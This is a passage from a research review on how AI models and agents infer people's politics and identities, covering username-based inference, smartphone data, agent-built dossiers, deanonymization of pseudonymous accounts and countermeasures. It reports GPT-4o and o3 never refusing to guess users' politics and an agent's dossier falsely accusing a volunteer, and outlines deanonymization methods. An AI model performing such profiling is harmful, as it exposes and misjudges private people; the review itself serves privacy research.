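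In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues tested two OpenAI models that could browse the web, GPT-4o and o3, on 1,384 X accounts whose owners had described their own politics in a 2018 survey. They gave the models only the account names and asked for each user's politics, age, sex and social class. In checks on other accounts, the researchers had found that such models could draw on posts, profile descriptions and profile pictures.

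Politics was the hardest of the four to infer. GPT-4o chose correctly between liberal, moderate and conservative more than half the time, and o3 less than half the time. Even GPT-4o may have done no better than someone who always answered "moderate". The researchers had merged the middle three of the survey's five answers into that category, so that answer might also have been right more than half the time. GPT-4o was significantly less accurate for conservatives than for the other two groups. Some people had probably changed their views in the years since the survey.

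That test cannot show what the pictures contributed, because the models could use everything on the account. The researchers tried to find out with 48 invented X accounts. Some had AI-generated profile pictures, but none of their posts contained images. X suspended 21 of the accounts, leaving 27. GPT-4o judged politics more accurately for accounts with a profile picture, but o3 did not, and no difference was statistically significant with so few accounts.

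The models also gave answers for suspended accounts, for which they could see only a name and a profile picture. A quick answer doesn't show that a model has much evidence, and the same is true of the character judgements that Lehr and colleagues got from faces.

The evidence is therefore thin, much thinner than for text. Lee and colleagues could compare a general model's predictions from political and non-political writing by the same users, but the photo studies include no such comparison.

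### How far the 2021 forecast has been tested

The later studies make two parts of Kosinski's forecast more plausible, those about extra pictures and about background. Liu and colleagues found that more photos helped, at least when the photos were hand-picked and the traits were non-political. Tömekçe and colleagues showed that a photo of a room or a street can reveal a good deal about someone who isn't in it, including traits related to politics, such as age, sex and location.

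But this support is indirect. The religion results in the test by Li and colleagues show that pictures can help greatly with visible traits but barely at all with beliefs. The 0.72 AUC that Kosinski hoped to improve on came from people with clear political labels, so a higher figure from a different sample would not prove an improvement.

A proper test would use one group of people, including moderates, who had reported their own politics. It would compare predictions from the face alone, from the whole photo and from several photos. Ideally the photos would be chosen at random from each person's account.

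It would also need to compare the model with a simple guess based on where each person lives. If a shop sign in a photo shows that someone lives in a county where 65% of voters chose one party, guessing that party will be right for about 65% of the voters there, even if the photo shows nothing about how the person's views differ from their neighbours'.

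## Studies on volunteers' own data, and what profiling costs

Studies of volunteers' own data can provide part of the test that the photo studies lack, mainly because volunteers can say whether an inference about them is true. Their data is also messier than a benchmark. A phone may hold screenshots, old appointments and contacts saved under nicknames, most of which reveal little about anyone's politics.

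The design has weaknesses too. People who care a lot about privacy are less likely to take part. Participants may also agree too readily with what they read, because many people think a vague statement like "You are sometimes too hard on yourself" describes them in particular. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect.

### Five inferences from a phone

Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, studied what an advertising company could learn from the data that people let apps read. They built an app called Priva-See and paid 465 adults in the United States $15 each to install it on their own phones.

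The app sent the researchers' server up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the phone's current location and ten photos, favouring those likely to be sensitive, such as screenshots. Two open models from Meta, Llama 3.3 70B for text and Llama 3.2 Vision 90B for photos, drafted inferences about subjects such as health, relationships and politics. A further step picked the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right. This took less than three minutes per person on average, and each participant then rated their five inferences.

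| Participant's rating | Share of inferences |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 48.8% |
| Somewhat accurate | 16.7% |
| Neither | 3.6% |
| Somewhat inaccurate | 13.1% |
| Extremely inaccurate | 17.8% |

On average, a participant saw two or three accurate inferences and one or two wrong ones. These averages don't show how often Priva-See could answer a particular question, because it chose its own topics and could skip any for which it had no evidence. Radway and colleagues point out that large data brokers averaged only 24.4% accuracy in an earlier study of gender and age brackets, but this comparison favors Priva-See because the brokers had to answer a fixed question.

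Vague wording probably helped as well. Nearly a quarter of the inferences (23.9%) concerned the user "or someone close to them". Suppose 5% of people have a certain illness, and a participant counts ten people as close. If the illness strikes independently, the chance that at least one of the eleven has it is

1 − 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.43

A statement that would be true of 5% of participants is therefore true of 43% once it covers the people around them. Participants saw only inferences about themselves. To measure this effect, the researchers could have also shown them inferences about a stranger and used the share they accepted as a baseline for the 48.8%.

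Some inferences were too specific for this to matter. One gave the participant's car insurance policy number, but Priva-See had read the number from a photo of an insurance card, which is closer to copying than inferring.

Participants also explained what the models had got wrong. The most common error was about income, which accounted for a third of the inaccuracies. Sometimes the models had inferred that a person was rich because they lived in a rich neighbourhood. This mistake may be less common in the wider population, because 28.7% of the participants earned under $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of Americans. Other inferences were out of date or described the wrong person. For example, the models linked one participant with horses because of photos of a girl beside a horse, but the rider was the participant's daughter.

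### The political inferences

Only 56 of the 2,325 inferences (2.4%) were about politics, so at most 12% of the participants saw one, even though the models had instructions to look for political views. Either phones seldom contain a strong political clue, or the final step usually selected other subjects. The breakdown by topic gives the number of inferences but not their accuracy, so the 48.8% figure cannot be taken as the accuracy of the political inferences.

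The evidence for political inferences varies widely in the published examples. One participant's contacts included a "Precinct Chair" and an organisation called "Democratic Poll Greeting", and the models inferred a strong connection to the Democratic Party. These contacts are nearly explicit evidence of the person's politics. Another participant had a contact at a state anti-abortion organisation, and the models inferred that this person was "likely a conservative or have connections to conservative organizations". The second half of that inference is true of anyone with such a contact. Participants rated both inferences accurate.

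In a third case, the models inferred that someone was probably a Democrat or liberal, citing the voting history and demographics of the neighbourhood where the phone was. Any model that reads photos would need to beat this simple guess from location. The guess is also less reliable than one from a home address, because the app recorded only where the phone was at that moment, which could have been an office or a friend's house. In the same explanation, the models also treated the neighbourhood's reputation for diversity as evidence that the user might be involved in the LGBTQ+ community.

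Radway and colleagues describe their accuracy figures as lower bounds, since a large company would have better models, more computing power and more than ten photos per person. Such a company would probably find more facts about most people. The argument is weaker for politics, because a thousand holiday photos may contain no more political information than ten.

About half of the eligible people who saw the study did not agree to take part. Those who did reported about as much concern about privacy on a standard questionnaire as participants in earlier studies. This is only partly reassuring, because those participants had also agreed to be studied.

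### A username and nothing else

Alizadeh and colleagues tested web-browsing models on 1,384 X accounts that also belonged to volunteers, who had shared their usernames in a 2018 survey. The survey produced 1,901 valid accounts, but 517 were no longer available under the same name by the time of the test, so the sample consists of people who had kept a public account under the same username for years. Only 18% of the people surveyed lived in the United States, and 43% lived in Britain.

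Politics was the hardest of the four traits to infer, partly because the researchers had merged mild views into the "moderate" category. A model therefore had to tell mild views from strong ones, and got no credit for calling a mildly conservative user "conservative". The American labels may also have made the task harder, since most of the sample was not American.

For the invented accounts, the researchers used GPT-4o to write 30 posts to fit an assigned age, sex, social class and political side. X had suspended some of these accounts, so they showed only a name and a picture, but the models identified their politics about as accurately as those of the other accounts. The models may therefore have relied on names and pictures even when posts were available. GPT-4o did worse on the conservative accounts and o3 on the liberal ones, while a small Llama model identified no conservatives. These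 differences could be due to chance because there were so few accounts, though GPT-4o also did worse on conservatives in the much larger survey sample.

The results give little evidence that the models can infer political views accurately. But users needed only a short question and a username to get an answer, and neither GPT-4o nor o3 ever refused.

### Agents against private investigators

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of a more thorough search. They built an agent, a system in which a language model searches for information, reads the results and decides what to look for next. It used only sources that anyone can query online, some for a fee. The researchers have not released the agent.

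In one experiment, the agent competed with three private investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. The agent and the investigators answered 88 questions about seven volunteers who had agreed to be investigated. Antipov (2026) reports the results in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, an article on a Russian security news site.

| | Correct answers | Average cost per volunteer |
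|---|---|---|
| Investigators, after about four hours | 55% | $284 |
| Agent, smaller budget | 55% | $16 |
| Agent, larger budget | 78% | $70 |

The agent matched the investigators at about one eighteenth of the cost. It also answered 15 questions that none of them managed to answer.

More spending brought diminishing returns. With between 12 and 13 questions per volunteer, the first $16 bought about seven correct answers, at a little over $2 each, and the next $54 bought about three more, at roughly $19 each.

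The investigators could use their usual databases and AI services, so the agent's advantage did not come simply from access to AI. However, they could not interview anyone, visit places or use certain offline sources, as they might in an ordinary case. The sample of seven volunteers was also very small, and the experiment does not show how many answers the investigators would have found with more time.

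In a second experiment, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that an average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photos and cost about $100. The 89 volunteers who read their dossiers in full and answered a questionnaire rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% found at least one fact they thought would be very hard to discover. One dossier revealed that two of a volunteer's relationships had overlapped, and another gave a home address that its occupant believed was not online.

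The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce a comparable dossier. At $72 an hour, that is about $2,200, or 22 times what the agent cost. This is weaker evidence than the contest with the investigators because it depends on guesses by volunteers, most of whom had probably never investigated anyone. A client might also be satisfied with a dossier much shorter than 12,800 words.

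Nearly 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in their dossiers. That may seem hard to square with their high ratings, but a long document can be mostly right and still contain mistakes. When the researchers examined the dossiers of 20 volunteers in detail, about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% were uncertain. If a dossier makes 100 claims and each has a 3% chance of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is

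1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Some errors were harmless, such as when the agent misidentified a Facebook account that a family had made for its cat as a volunteer's sister. More seriously, it wrongly accused one volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could ruin a career. 爱范儿 reports that 13% of the false statements assessed could have caused serious harm. A reader who has just confirmed a dozen true details in the same document may well believe these statements.

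Paleka and colleagues describe the 88 questions as covering family, relationships and location. Political views are not on that list, so the 55% and 78% figures don't measure how accurately an agent can infer them. The questions also had factual answers, such as an address or a relative's name, which someone may have recorded, but a person who has never expressed a political view has left no such record.

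### Practical obscurity

The agent could still expose someone's politics by finding what they have written under another name. Some volunteers had used pseudonymous accounts for years, and their dossiers included those accounts. If someone argues about politics on such an account, linking it to their real name reveals their views without anyone having to infer them.

These connections were often possible before, but making them took a lot of work. Paleka and colleagues write that "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation". An old forum post, a list of prizewinners on a university website and a friend's photo from a party may all be public, but they reveal much less until someone finds all three and realises that they concern the same person. Practical obscurity depends on the effort this takes rather than on secrecy or law.

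Some of the same researchers had tested this protection for pseudonymous accounts earlier in the year. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tried to match accounts on the discussion site Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles, match Reddit users across film forums, and match the earlier and later halves of one person's Reddit history. Their system extracted identifying details from each account's posts, searched for likely candidates, and then compared the best ones more closely.

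At its best, Lermen and colleagues' language-model method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were right. The best method without a language model found almost none at the same precision. They conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users.

That conclusion is too broad for people who take care to hide their identity. To check their matches, the researchers needed Hacker News users whose profiles referred to their accounts elsewhere. They removed these references for the test, but people who link their accounts openly have less reason to avoid mentioning their job or city in their posts. Someone who hides their identity on purpose should be harder to match. The results are more worrying for the many users who have relied on nobody bothering to look.

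### The five costs of political profiling

Whether AI has made political profiling easier depends on what was stopping people before. The table lists five obstacles and compares a trained classifier with a general model on each.

| Cost | Trained classifier | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Needs many people whose politics are known | Needs none to guess, but some to measure accuracy |
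| Skill | Statistics and programming | A written question for a simple guess, programming for an agent |
| Access to material | Bulk access to users' records | Can look up some public pages itself, but not private ones |
| Computing | Almost nothing per person | Under a cent to read some posts, $16 to $100 for an investigation in the tests |
| Checking | High if errors matter | Also high if errors matter |

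The cost of labelled data has fallen the most, because a general model does not need a quiz like the one used in the 2013 study of Likes. But a profiler who skips collecting labels does not know how often the model's guesses are right. An accuracy figure measured on American Reddit users may not apply to British nurses, and the profiler can check only by asking some British nurses about their politics.

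The skill needed depends on how much the profiler wants to know. Anyone can type a question about a username, as Lee and colleagues warned. Priva-See had an app, a secure computing cluster and instructions that Radway and colleagues spent a long time refining, and Paleka's team had to build its agent. Once such a system exists, however, other people can use it without understanding how it works. Du, Li and colleagues, in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, have shown that a group of agents can both collect posts from pseudonymous accounts and extract sensitive details from them, which leaves less work for the person who starts the search.

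Access to data has changed less evenly. Browsing models can open some public pages for users without bulk access to a platform's data, which helps them profile a few people at a time. Platforms can still block automated visits or charge for large collections, and private data remains unavailable unless someone grants access or leaks it.

App makers have easier access to personal data. In early 2026, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and WhatsApp all disclosed on Google's app store that they collect contacts, location and photos. Once a company has a user's permission, access may cost it almost nothing extra, though the people in the user's contacts and photos have not given theirs.

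### Reading a million accounts

The computing cost of reading posts is easy to estimate. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and companies usually charge by the million. The basic formula is

cost = number of people × tokens per person × price per token

Suppose someone wants to guess the political views of one million users and already has 5,000 tokens of posts from each, or roughly 3,750 English words. Prices differ widely between models, but at a round figure of $1 per million tokens, processing all five billion tokens would cost $5,000, or half a cent per person. A 50-token answer about each person, at $5 per million tokens, would add $250.

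Human readers would cost far more. Staab and colleagues spent about 112 hours labelling 520 Reddit profiles, or 13 minutes each. At that speed, a million profiles would take 215,000 hours, more than 100 people working full time for a year. The gap is smaller when a system does more work for each person it profiles. HolmesEye, for instance, was only about three times as fast as people at judging sets of ten photos.

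Reading posts is also much cheaper than finding them. Commissioning a $100 dossier on each of the million users would cost $100 million, and even the $16 search that matched the investigators would cost $16 million. The price of half a cent applies only to someone who already has the posts, such as the platform or a company that has bought or copied them.

A general model is expensive to run compared with a trained classifier. Once a researcher has fitted a logistic regression, scoring another person takes a few hundred multiplications, which cost practically nothing. But the general model saves money at the start because nobody has to collect labels for it. If a campaign group had to pay 4,000 people $3 each to report their politics and share their posts, it would spend $12,000 before scoring anyone. At half a cent per person, the general model would be cheaper for scoring up to 2.4 million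 people.

| People to profile | Classifier, including labels | General model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $12,000 | $0.05 |
| 10,000 | $12,000 | $50 |
| 1 million | $12,000 | $5,000 |
| 10 million | $12,000 | $50,000 |

Not having to collect thousands of labels to train a classifier matters most to an employer with ten job applicants, a harasser with one target, or anyone else interested in only a few people. Collecting that many labels for so few people would have made no sense. A large platform gains less because it already has its users' records and could have trained classifiers years ago.

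### The cost of being right

AI agents have made it cheaper to check facts that appear in some record, such as an address, because they can compare several sources and report where they disagree. An unstated political view is much harder to check, because an agent that rereads the same posts may only repeat the original mistake. Asking the person could settle it, but would also alert them, and they might not answer honestly.

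Checking a tool's guesses can easily cost more than making them. In the earlier example of a view held by 5% of the population, the tool flagged 257,000 people out of a million, most of them wrongly. A further search on each of them, at $16 per person, would cost $4.1 million, over 800 times the $5,000 it took to read everyone's posts. Paleka and colleagues did not test whether such a search can confirm a political view. A profiler who doesn't need to be right about each person can skip this expense, and the people wrongly flagged may never find out.

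## Removing names and hiding clues: tests of protection

People who want to keep their politics private can post without their name, withhold likes, posts and photos that hint at their views, or change what they post so that it reveals less. Companies that publish data about their users can protect them in the same ways. Researchers have tested all three protections, but rarely for hiding political views.

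### Film ratings without names

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed identifying details, leaving only ratings and dates. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that this did not make the records anonymous.

Nearly everyone's list of films is unusual. Suppose 1% of subscribers rated each of three films, and people choose films independently. About 4,800 subscribers would have rated the first film and 48 the first two, but on average fewer than one would have rated all three. Real choices are not independent, but the scores and dates of the ratings narrow the search further.

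Narayanan and Shmatikov compared what someone might know about a subscriber with every record in the dataset. Films with fewer ratings counted for more, so a match on a film with 100 ratings had two and a half times the weight of a match on one with 100,000. They accepted the top-scoring record only if it scored well above the runner-up. Eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, were enough to single out 99% of records if the dates were right to within two weeks. Two ratings with dates right to within three days were enough for 68% of records.

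Narayanan and Shmatikov then tried to match Netflix records to people who publicly reviewed films on IMDb under real names or pseudonyms. They used only a few dozen reviewers because the site's terms restricted automated collection. For two reviewers, the best-matching Netflix record led the runner-up by 28 and 15 standard deviations. For nearly all the others, the lead was two or less. The researchers had no way to confirm either match, but leads of that size are very unlikely to be chance.

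One of the two people had rated *Fahrenheit 9/11* and a documentary about Noam Chomsky on Netflix but not in public. Narayanan and Shmatikov wrote that they could "immediately find his political orientation" from these ratings, but they did not say what it was or check it with the person. Both films are openly political, so the guess may well have been right, but it took no subtle inference once the match had exposed the private ratings. Other guesses were much more speculative, such as that a low rating for *Super Size Me*, a film about fast food, might be related to the person's size.

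Netflix also said it had altered some of the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov found the records of two acquaintances and compared them with the originals. At most 1 of 306 ratings differed in one record and 5 of 229 in the other. Heavier changes would have protected people better but made the data less useful for the contest.

### How few details single someone out

Companies that release nameless records often publish only a sample, which lets them argue that any apparent match might be somebody else. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, worked out how often that argument holds. Suppose a population would contain, on average, m people besides the target with the same combination of details. Then, approximately:

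chance that nobody else shares the details = e^(−m)

chance that a match is the right person = (1 − e^(−m)) ÷ m

Their example is William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts whose record another researcher, Latanya Sweeney, had found in hospital data with the names removed. Weld's postcode, date of birth and sex give an m of about 0.54, so there was a 58% chance that nobody else shared them. Sweeney's chance of having the right person was higher, at 77%, because even if one other person had the same details, the match would be right half the time. If the record had also shown that Weld had five children, her chance of being right would have been 99.8%.

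Rocher and colleagues used the same method to estimate that 15 demographic details would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique. The abstract applies this figure to all Americans. The figure is a model's estimate from a 5% census sample, not a count of people actually identified. A unique record also remains nameless until someone finds the same details next to a name, but many datasets make that easy. Rocher and colleagues mention the myPersonality data, which had no names but included age, gender, location and status updates.

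### Linking accounts with language models

Most of what people write online is unstructured text, unlike ratings and census answers. Lermen and colleagues used language models to do similar matching on ordinary posts. At best, they found 68% of true matches at 90% precision. The table gives the results at 99% precision, where only one proposed match in a hundred is wrong.

| Test | Possible matches | Found by language models | Found by an older method |
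|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Earlier and later halves of a Reddit history | 10,000 | about a third | about 0% |
| Reddit users across film forums | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |

The film test is the closest to the Netflix study, and its result is low partly because most people had posted so little. Nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, the method found 3.1% of these users but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Posting less under a pseudonym therefore seems to help.

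In all three tests, everyone had a true match among the candidates, but someone looking for a named person's secret account usually doesn't know whether there is one. Suppose 100 people out of 10,000 have such an account. A tool picks the right account for 50 of them, the wrong account for two, and a false match for 2% of the other 9,900 people, which is 198. Only 50 of its 250 proposals are right, or 20%. If all 10,000 people had an account and the tool's rates stayed the same, 96% would be right.

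Lermen and colleagues report that one version of their method could still find about 9% of true matches at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. To do so, it could falsely match no more than about one in a million of the people without one. The claim may be right, but they tested only 5,000 such people, which is too few to establish it. Their result can mean only that the method made no false matches among those 5,000. If the method actually matched one in 5,000 of them falsely, a test of this size would still show no false matches more than a third of the time, yet precision would be about 4%.

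They also tested an agent with web access on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. In the researchers' judgement, the agent identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named the wrong person for two and refused or gave no name for the other 22. Unlike the Hacker News users, these scientists had not linked their accounts to their names, so the result is better evidence that partial redaction can fail. Each agent search on a Hacker News profile cost between $1 and $4.

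None of these tests measured political views, but they matter to anyone who discusses politics under a pseudonym.

### Hiding the revealing Likes

Another option is to keep the name and hide the clues. The 2013 study of Likes found that few users labelled gay had liked explicitly gay pages, so hiding only the obvious items may not be enough. In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (2016), Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues asked how many Likes a person would have to hide to prevent an inference if they knew exactly which ones it depended on.

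The researchers rebuilt the 2013 model using myPersonality data. For each trait, they treated the highest-scoring tenth of users as the people an advertiser would target. They then removed each targeted user's Likes one at a time, starting with the one that raised the score most, until the score fell below the cut-off.

For example, suppose the cut-off is 1.0 and a user has five Likes that add 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the score, for a total of 1.7. Hiding the first Like lowers the score to 1.1, and hiding the second as well lowers it to 0.6, which is below the cut-off. Hiding the three weakest Likes instead would leave the score at 1.1, still above the cut-off.

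People targeted as Democrats had to hide about 8.5 Likes on average, and the typical Democrat in the data had 262. Users wrongly classified as Democrats had to hide only two. But these numbers depend heavily on the model.

| Model | Likes to hide to avoid being targeted as a Democrat |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on 100 components, as in 2013 | 8.5 |
| Logistic regression on the Likes themselves | 9.4 |
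| Naive Bayes | 65.4 |

Naive Bayes is a simple method that treats every Like as separate evidence. If someone has liked ten pages about the same senator, the method counts all ten in full, so hiding a few makes little difference. Chen and colleagues note that a company could make hiding much harder by switching to such a model, though its predictions would be slightly less accurate.

Escaping the top tenth also gives a user only modest privacy. About 60% of the people with a political label in this dataset were Democrats, so a user who drops just below the cut-off probably still looks like a Democrat. The user also needs to know each Like's weight, which only the model's owner can supply. A general language model has no fixed list of weights.

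The protection also wears off as people like more things. Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023) tested this with a larger set of myPersonality data in *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*. More than 80% of the people who were targeted as Republicans and hid the Likes responsible were later targeted again. This is unsurprising, because people who hide their Like for one country singer are likely to like another.

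Goethals and colleagues found that hiding whole groups of related Likes protected people for longer but did more damage to other predictions, including ones users might want, such as those behind personalised recommendations. If the Likes that suggest someone's politics also suggest their taste in music, hiding them makes both harder to predict.

Platforms that remove categories for everyone have a similar problem with substitutes. Goethals and colleagues cite reporting by The Markup, a news organisation, that Facebook had stopped letting advertisers choose "Hispanic culture" as an interest but still offered "Spanish language".

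### What friends give away

Even if a person hides every Like, their friends may not hide anything. Garcia (2017) studied this problem in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, using data from the defunct social network Friendster. Scientific American reported that Garcia used members' personal information to infer the relationship status and sexual orientation of contacts who had no Friendster account.

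Garcia retraced the network's growth and found that the predictions improved as more people joined and as members shared more of their contact lists. The two effects multiplied. For example, suppose someone outside the network has 50 friends. If 10% of them are members and 20% of those share their contacts, the network can connect one friend to the outsider. If 40% are members and 60% of those share, it can connect twelve.

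Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* adds Garcia's caution that the study shows only that platforms could build such profiles, not that they do. The study also did not test political views. The method should work fairly well for them where friends tend to agree, and Barberá's estimates from followed accounts relied on a similar tendency. But the method could easily misjudge someone whose friends disagree with them.

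In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) studied what friends' writing reveals about a person. They collected about 31 million tweets from 927 people and the 15 accounts each person mentioned most. They then estimated how often an ideal algorithm could predict a person's next word.

The limit on prediction accuracy was about 53% using the person's own earlier tweets. It was about the same using only the posts of eight or nine contacts. Bagrow and colleagues extended the trend to many more contacts and estimated a limit of 61% from contacts alone and 64% from contacts and the person together. They concluded that 95% of the information needed to predict someone may remain on a platform after that person leaves.

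That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because much of any English sentence is predictable whoever writes it. When Bagrow and colleagues replaced the real contacts with unrelated users, the limit was still 51%, which is 80% of the 64%. The friends' contribution is the difference between 51% and 61%. Guessing a word also differs from guessing a vote, since friends' posts may reveal that someone will mention the election without revealing whom that person supports.

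So withholding information helps, but it works best for people who know what a particular model relies on, keep hiding new items, and have discreet friends.

### Rewriting text

People who want to keep posting could have a language model remove the clues first. The complaint about a "hook turn", from which GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, would lose little if it mentioned "an awkward turn" instead. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Staab and others in which language models anonymised text this way while keeping it useful.

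Removing only direct identifiers protects people much less. In one test, Lermen and colleagues had a language model strip names, handles and personal links from 338 Hacker News profiles but keep employers, interests and other background. Their agent still correctly identified 67% of the people, and 90% of the names it gave were right. They also cite a study of medical records and chatbot conversations in which commercial redaction tools left enough context to infer sensitive traits. Thorough redaction can work better. In another study they cite, even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

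Political views are harder to hide than location, because the opinion is often the point of the post. A rewriter can take the city out of a complaint about traffic, but if it takes the opinion out of an argument for gun control, there is no argument left. In the closest experiment to a test of rewriting, Lee and colleagues used an imperfect filter to delete comments that looked political. GPT-4o became less accurate but still did well above guessing. Careful rewriting might protect people better than deletion, but it might also leave slight differences in wording and interests that a stronger model could use.

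A model that helps someone write can also add clues, as the InferPriv tests showed.

### Shielding images

Researchers have tried to protect photos with changes that people barely notice but that disrupt a model. In *Who Can See Through You?*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed each pixel's colour values by at most 6 on a scale of 0 to 255. Their software repeatedly made small changes that raised the chance of a model answering "unknown" to personal questions, such as the owner's income, while still letting it answer ordinary ones, such as what is on the table.

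They tested this on 522 everyday photos and three older open models. The table shows how often each model gave an answer.

| Model | Personal questions, original photo | Personal questions, shielded photo | Ordinary questions, original photo | Ordinary questions, shielded photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 77.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 93.6% | 13.6% | 97.0% | 94.7% |
| Otter | 93.1% | 24.8% | 93.4% | 88.6% |

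Usefulness fell by only two to five percentage points. Masking the sensitive parts of a picture protected privacy less and reduced usefulness more. The models still answered 61% to 70% of personal questions, but only 78% to 85% of ordinary ones.

These figures count how often a model answered, whether or not it was correct. A wild guess about someone's income counts as a failure of the shield, and a refusal counts as a success, even if the model would have guessed wrong. The eight traits included age, sex, income, occupation and location, but not political views. The shield was weaker against questions that Fan and colleagues had not used in preparing the photos. InstructBLIP answered 32% of these and Otter 36%.

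The more serious weakness is that the protection barely carried over from one model to another. A photo shielded against Otter had almost no protection against the other two, and protection carried over only slightly between BLIP2 and InstructBLIP, which have similar designs. Fan and colleagues did not test newer models, but these results give little reason to expect the shield to work on them. The software also needs access to a model's internal calculations to make a shield, and companies with closed models do not provide that access.

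Profilers have an advantage over time because they can save a shielded photo and try each new model on it for years. The person shielding the photo has to guess in advance which models profilers will use.

### What people try, and what they expect

Most people use simpler methods of protection. *Through Their Eyes* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 17 people in China, most of them students, about what AI could infer from videos they post. Fourteen said models could infer their location, and 13 mentioned age or gender. One participant was "dumbfounded" when a model named the street from a photo of a pigeon.

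Participants blurred parts of their videos, covered them with mosaics or posted less, but many doubted that this would work against advanced AI. They wanted platforms to provide automatic protection and clearer controls. The interviews included too few people to show how common these views are, and participants' beliefs about AI are not evidence of what it can do.

Their doubts are still reasonable. Blurring removes what the person has noticed, such as a face or a street sign, but a guess about politics may be based on something they would never think to cover, like the truck on the porch in the earlier example. Covering everything that might matter would leave very little of the video.

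### Rules and refusals

AI companies can forbid customers from profiling people, train their models to refuse, and watch for accounts that break the rules. In the tests described so far, GPT-4V declined about half of the plainly worded questions about people's photos, while GPT-4o and o3 never declined to guess a user's politics from an X username. These are old models, and later ones may behave differently.

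A model can refuse a harmful request only if it recognises the request as harmful. A question about a named person's politics is easy to spot, but a request to summarise a set of comments is harder because people make such requests every day for harmless reasons. For this reason, Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking misuse. In one of their tests, a model refused to summarise 83 users' comments, but because of inappropriate content rather than the purpose of the summaries.

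Monitoring by AI providers may do more against mass profiling than against a stalker or a curious employer. One question about a colleague looks like any other, but an account that processes a million people's posts leaves a pattern that the provider could investigate, at least if the customer doesn't spread the work out.

Neither rules nor monitoring reach a model that someone runs on their own computers. In the smartphone study, the researchers drafted the inferences with Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download, on a cluster they controlled. A provider cannot see or suspend such use, or recall copies people already have. Restrictions on hosted models still matter while those models are more accurate. In the Reddit test, for instance, GPT-4o did better than the small Llama-3.1-8B. But that advantage shrinks as open models improve, and it may not matter to a profiler who doesn't need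 to be right.

Limits on access to data apply whichever model a profiler uses. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms cap how much user data outsiders can request, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports. Facebook limited access to Likes in this way, which stopped outside researchers as well as profilers. Such limits cannot protect posts that someone has already copied, and the platform itself can still make the same inferences.

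## Harm: persuasion experiments, government monitoring and self-censorship

A guess about someone's politics causes harm only when somebody acts on it or the person fears that somebody will. Campaigns can use guesses to tailor their messages, and even poor guesses may help them, because sending one voter the wrong ad costs almost nothing. Officials, employers or harassers can use guesses to single people out, and mistakes can lead them to target the wrong person. People may also keep quiet because they expect to be watched, even if the tools don't work and nobody has guessed anything about them.

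### What is known about Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz app to collect Facebook data for the parent company of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Roughly 270,000 people installed the app, which also gathered data about their friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The plan was to predict personality from Likes, much as the 2013 study had done, and use the scores to target American voters.

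The US Federal Trade Commission ruled in 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data by deception. Britain's Information Commissioner, whose staff had seized the company's servers, reported in 2020 that it used mostly standard methods and that some employees had worried about its public claims. Executives conceded that they had not used personality profiles in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and Aleksandr Kogan, who had collected the data, said the scores were too inaccurate for targeting individuals. The scandal showed how easily an outsider could take data on millions of people, but it is poor evidence about persuasion because nobody has shown that the profiles changed votes.

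### Matching ads to personalities

Better evidence seemed to come from *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which reported experiments with Facebook ads. The researchers could not target people by personality directly, so they chose users who had liked pages associated with a trait, such as extraversion. Ads matched to the trait drew up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ones.

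In the largest experiment, ads for a beauty retailer reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. Users who saw an ad that matched their supposed personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy as those who saw a mismatched ad. If the two groups were the same size, the matched ads led to about 80 more sales than the mismatched ones.

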